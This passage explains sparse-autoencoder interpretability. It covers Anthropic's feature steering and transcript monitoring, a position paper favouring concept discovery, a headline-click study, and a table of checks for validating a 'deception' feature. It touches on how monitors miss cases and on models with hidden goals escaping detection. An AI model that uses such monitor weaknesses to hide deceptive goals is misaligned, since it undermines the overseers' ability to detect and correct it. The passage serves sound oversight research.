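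Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so a developer who has tested a feature on one version of a model can't assume it works the same way in the next. The steering experiments used earlier versions of Mythos Preview, not the final one.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

*Position*, by Peng, Kleinberg, Garg and colleagues, offers an explanation for the mixed record of SAEs. Detection and steering start with a known concept, and other methods usually work better for those tasks. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to specify.

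To find out what makes people click on news headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and used those features' labels as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated them more helpful. The researchers also applied SAEs to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic responses.

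An unreliable feature does less damage when researchers use it to suggest hypotheses than when they use it as a monitor, where each missed case is a failure of the monitor. Once a label has suggested that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can identify those headlines directly and count the clicks. They no longer need the feature, so it doesn't matter if it missed some of the headlines.

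*Position* doesn't rule out using features for known concepts. It cites Arad and colleagues as evidence of progress and acknowledges that some researchers consider steering and similar tasks the most important ones. Anthropic's monitoring falls somewhere in between, because it starts with a list of known concepts but uses features to find transcripts worth reading, and people can then judge the behaviour.

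Discovery is also limited, because a search through a dictionary can find only the features the dictionary contains. Failing to find a feature for a hidden goal is therefore poor evidence that the model has no such goal. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of what a model represents may not fit a human label.

### Checks before relying on a label

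How much checking a label needs depends on its use. Someone looking for transcripts to read can start with a rough label, since reading the transcripts will expose the false alarms. A monitor that runs without human review needs evidence on missed cases, false alarms and whether the feature responds to unrelated factors. Steering needs separate tests, because a feature that detects something well may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

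| Premise | Check |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on deception in the examples behind the label | Read examples from the whole range of activation, group them by meaning, and see whether one description fits every group |
| It is active whenever there is deception | Start with known lies, including kinds absent from the examples, and report recall for each kind. Compare it with a probe on the original activations |
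| It is active only when there is deception | Try honest text about deception, such as fraud reports and fiction, and calculate precision for the rate of deception expected in actual use |
| Its activation doesn't vary with unrelated factors | Write lies and honest answers on the same set of topics and in the same styles, and compare the full range of activations across them |
| Changing it changes deception and nothing else | Turn it up and down by several amounts in different contexts, measure other behaviours too, and repeat the test whenever the model is retrained |
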